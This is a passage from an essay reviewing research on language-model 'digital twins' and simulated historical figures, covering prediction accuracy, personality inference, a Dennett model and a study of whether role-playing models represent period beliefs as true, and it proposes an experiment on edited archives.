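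In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and also tested models given less information about each person. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between predicted and actual answers, as a share of the scale's range. Correlation measures whether predictions were higher for people whose actual answers were higher.

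| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers made the twins no more accurate, to any significant degree, than 14 facts such as age, religion and income.

A model can be accurate on average without distinguishing between individuals. Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A model that predicts 5 for everyone is off by 1.2 points on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.80. A second model predicts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It is always two points too low, so its accuracy is only 0.67, but it puts all five people in the right order. Only the second model would help a reader who wanted to know how one person differed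 from the others.

Other studies have found larger gains from personal information. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey. One model's accuracy rose from about 0.66 with no personal information to 0.76 with answers to more than 700 questions, and the best correlation in the study was 0.59. However, they drew their 183 test questions at random from the same survey. Many were about jobs, housing and migration, and only about seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* reports that its simulations agreed more with the participants than with the underlying model's default answers, unlike Peng and colleagues' twins. The quality of the record and the choice of questions both seem to affect the results.

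### Whether a person's own writing helps

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested records more like a biographer's in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had each model answer a personality questionnaire as if it were the person who wrote them. The questionnaire scores people from 1 to 5 on five traits, including openness to new ideas and agreeableness. For comparison, the researchers had the same models answer without reading any posts, and also drew random scores from the distribution in a survey of more than 130,000 people.

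GPT-4's scores for openness were off by 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.68 for the random draws. But two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, were off by only 0.47 without being given any text. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users but 1.1 for the least open quarter, which was worse than the random draws. Half the users scored 4.25 or higher, so a model that described nearly everyone as open-minded would look accurate on average but be wrong about the people whose views were unusual.

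The posts helped in some cases. Reading them cut Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68, but random draws had an error of 0.75, so most of the improvement only made up for Llama's poor default answers.

Longer texts did not reliably help either. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 increasingly long portions of six texts, its error sometimes fell, sometimes fluctuated and sometimes rose. Six texts are too few to settle the question, and all four models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may do better, especially with long texts.

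Even when the researchers replaced the posts with people's actual trait scores, only GPT-4 gave convincing answers, mainly for extraversion and neuroticism.

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested values directly, rather than personality, in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and trust. GPT-4o read 200 statements of a person's views, then chose between opposing statements on other questions to predict that person's answers. It was right 63.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent without the statements. Always choosing the most common answer worldwide would have scored 65.0 per cent.

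The 200 statements contained more information than GPT-4o extracted. A simple statistical method found the respondents whose answers were most like the person's and predicted the majority answer among them, which was right 73.7 per cent of the time. A small language model that Jiang and colleagues trained on the survey did slightly better. Both methods need answers from thousands of comparable people. Nobody surveyed the Athenians of Epicurus' day, so a model of his values cannot use answers from similar people.

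### What a one-hour interview leaves out

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) looked for where information about a person gets lost. An AI interviewer asked 46 adults ten open questions about their lives, then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas, each a choice between competing values or obligations. The researchers had GPT-5 predict these responses.

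GPT-5 was right 40.0 per cent of the time when given the full interview transcript and 39.2 per cent when given no information about the person. The majority answer among the other participants was right 40.7 per cent of the time. The study is too small to rule out a slight benefit from the interview, but its results make a gain of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

Another AI model then examined 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85 per cent of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. Because knowing the answer could lead the model to see evidence only in hindsight, it also read the transcripts without being told the answers or predictions. It found something relevant for 52 per cent of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation for only nine combinations.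 Where there was relevant material, the option it favoured matched the person's choice 35 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the majority answer. A second AI model largely agreed with these judgements, but no human checked them.

The follow-up questions in the interviews did help GPT-5 identify participants' self-reported personality types, raising its success rate from 33 to 54 per cent. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. Traits can be a poor guide to those policies, as the two Stoics who disagreed about the grain merchant at Rhodes show.

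Su and colleagues suggest asking people how they handled similar trade-offs in the past. By the same reasoning, a historian might learn more from an account of one hard choice than from many pages of general maxims, but this is still a conjecture. Some participants answered fixed questions of roughly this kind, such as one about when they had broken one of their own rules, and GPT-5's predictions did not improve.

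A person's stated opinion on a subject can help much more than a description of the person. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 British people for their opinions on subjects such as universal basic income, before and after they read three online comments. Demographic and personality details did not consistently help six language models predict the second opinion. All six failed without the first opinion, but when they were given it, five showed no systematic lean in either direction. Those five were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

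### From Dennett to later researchers

The best-known attempt to model a philosopher dates from 2023, when the technology was much weaker. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett and then the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best. For each question, 425 participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

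*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models* (Strasser, 2023) reports a test in which people tried to tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's own answers from those of a language model trained on his writing. Experts on Dennett were right 51 per cent of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48 per cent, while ordinary participants did little better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The model had not simply copied his books, since a plagiarism checker found only 5 per cent similarity.

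These scores measure how much the answers sounded like Dennett, not how many he would have endorsed. A fluent answer in his style could still misstate his view. Dennett died in 2024, so he can no longer judge a model's answers to new questions.

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made it harder for a model to succeed by imitating style. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, they collected papers by 217 AI researchers and asked language models to reason about a problem from each researcher's later work, on a topic absent from the earlier papers. Another model compared the results with the researcher's own reasoning and scored them from 1 to 5. One of the models tested, Llama 3.1, scored 3.22 with no papers, 3.13 with the researcher's earlier papers and 2.94 with someone else's. The earlier papers did help Llama slightly in avoiding approaches the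 researcher had criticised, raising its separate score for this from 3.20 to 3.32.

### Whether a model playing Darwin believes Darwin

A language model can speak as a historical figure without reasoning from that figure's beliefs. Charles Darwin's contemporaries thought that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and a model playing Darwin will readily say so. In June 2026, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated what happens inside the model when it does this, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*

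The main experiments used Llama 3.3 and 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and five general types from past eras. The simplest method was instructing the model to play the character. A stronger one was training it on 300 questions with answers in character. The strongest, Open Character Training, also taught it a written description of the character's outlook and had it practise describing itself as the character.

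To see what the model represented as true, the researchers used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. They set the scale so that a typical false statement scored 0 and a typical true one scored 1. Training on the 300 answers raised the score of the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, while Open Character Training raised it by about 0.12.

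The researchers also had the model assert a period belief, then told it that many experts disagreed.

| Llama 3.3's behaviour | Trained on 300 answers | Open Character Training |
|---|---|---|
| Stood by the false belief when challenged | 14% | 62% |
| Reasoned from the false belief on a related question | 35% | 70% |

After the same training, the model stood by 65 per cent of the period's true beliefs, so the low figure of 14 per cent does not mean that it backed down from everything. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a truth probe may partly detect how plausible or coherent a statement sounds, so they also relied on behaviour.

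The statements in this study were mostly about facts, but mistakes about a person's factual beliefs can lead to mistakes about their values. A model that answers as Epicurus but draws on modern medicine might have him recommend medication for the fear of death instead of the study of nature.

### Testing models of the dead

Wilkens (2026) points out in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* that nobody alive remembers social life before about 1930, so researchers have to test historical models against the surviving record, despite its gaps and biases.

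Suppose researchers build a model of Socrates from half of Plato's early dialogues and test it on the other half. A high score would show that the model had learned how Plato's character talks, including anything Plato made up. Testing it on Xenophon's account would mostly measure how far Plato and Xenophon agree. A model built from half of Darwin's autobiography as his family published it in 1887 might predict the other half very well. It could still miss the moral objection his family had cut, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

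The test material may also have been in the model's training data, a concern Peng and colleagues raise about well-known surveys and experiments. Plato's dialogues are all over the internet, so the model may have been trained on the half that was held back from its instructions.

### Errors that come from the model

Ancient reporters had their own habits and purposes, and language models add different distortions. Modern assumptions are the hardest to remove. Wilkens describes work by Ted Underwood and colleagues in which showing a current model some period prose did not make it write consistently in the period's style. Further training produced text that passed simple automated checks but did not fool human experts. They tentatively concluded that a model may have to learn from period texts from the start. Other researchers have trained a fairly large model only on English texts published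 before 1931, but far less text survives from ancient Athens.

Models can also be more accurate and rational than the people they imitate. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) used a classic test in which an irrelevant number influences people's estimates of how many countries there are in Africa. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct figure of 54 in 99.95 per cent of cases. In another test, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but only 0.2 per cent of those twins did. Such twins would make almost anyone look more consistent than they are.

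Some errors reflect a model's default values. Su and colleagues found 31 cases in which GPT-5 cited suitable evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. It tended to predict that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, when they had been more pragmatic or had accepted a real sacrifice. Patients' relatives seem to make a similar mistake when they let their own wishes influence their predictions. Relatives' errors differ from one family to the next, but if thousands of people use the same language model to reconstruct different thinkers' views, it may skew all of those views in the same direction.

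A model may also reproduce a figure's popular image instead of what the records show. Wilkens cites a study in which a language model played 101 authors based on real ones and flattened the differences between those of the same race. Instructions to correct this often made the model leave out race altogether. A model could easily misrepresent Epicurus in a similar way, because his name has come to mean a lover of fine food, although he taught that plain bread and water could give the highest pleasure.

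Finally, models invent details. Su and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which language models made up claims about the people they were imitating. Invented details are harder to spot when the model does not state them. Zhang and Ma explain that telling a model someone is 65 may lead it to assume that the person is retired, in poorer health or on a lower income. A biographer would probably know that these were guesses, but a twin's answer does not show which assumptions went into it.

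### Changing the record on purpose

Several of these studies varied the record that the model received. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared people's original answers with written summaries of them. When the models had all the available material, every model predicted more accurately from the original answers, by margins ranging from less than half a percentage point to almost ten. Giving the models the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing questions at random. Zhang and Ma found that a selection of answers closely related to personality predicted personality nearly as well as the full set.

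*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summarising the interviews in Park and colleagues' study barely reduced accuracy, but that models did worse with a summary of the Twin-2K-500 answers than with the original answers. It also tests whether models do better when the record is sorted into a person's background, way of making decisions, and preferences.

The changes to the records in these studies were neutral, like damage to a papyrus or a librarian's new filing system. None were made by an editor who wanted the person to look different. To learn how an editor such as Emma Darwin affects a model's conclusions, researchers could start with living people willing to share large private archives. The participants would answer questions about their values and about specific dilemmas, and answer them again two weeks later to show how consistent they were. The researchers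 would then prepare several versions of each archive.

| Version of the archive | Historical counterpart |
|---|---|
| Complete | None |
| Shortened at random | Accidental loss |
| A relative removes every doubt about religion | Darwin's autobiography in 1887 |
| An admirer chooses 50 passages | A disciple's handbook |
| A stranger restates everything in new words | Cicero's use of Panaetius |
| An editor adds a moral to each story | Athenaeus on luxury, if Gorman and Gorman are right |

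Each model would read one version at a time and estimate the person's values. Suppose someone rates the importance of religion in their life at 2 out of 10. A model might estimate 3 from the complete archive, 4 from one shortened at random, and 7 from one that a devout relative had shortened by the same amount. Of the four-point rise, one point would be due to the loss of text and three to the relative's choices about what to remove.

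The model should also estimate the person's values with no archive and with a different person's archive. Without these comparisons, finding little or no difference between its answers for the complete and edited archives could be misleading. The model may have corrected for the editing, or it may have ignored the archive and given the answer it would give for anyone. Su and colleagues' results suggest that the second explanation is a real possibility, so it would make sense to begin with values that the model can recover from the complete archive.

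Another useful step would be to tell the model how the editor worked. A good reasoner who learns that a relative removed every religious doubt should become less certain and stop treating the lack of doubts as evidence of faith. If the estimate stayed at 7, the model would be treating the edited archive as a fair sample. If it fell towards 3 and the model reported more uncertainty, scholars would have some reason to trust the model with archives whose editors' habits they already know.

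Using private archives would also avoid testing models on documents from their training data. But these archives are much larger than most ancient records, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with only a few pages from each person. They would also need editors who behave like the historical ones. For example, someone studying Athenaeus could show volunteers his surviving changes to Herodotus and ask them to edit a stranger's letters the same way.
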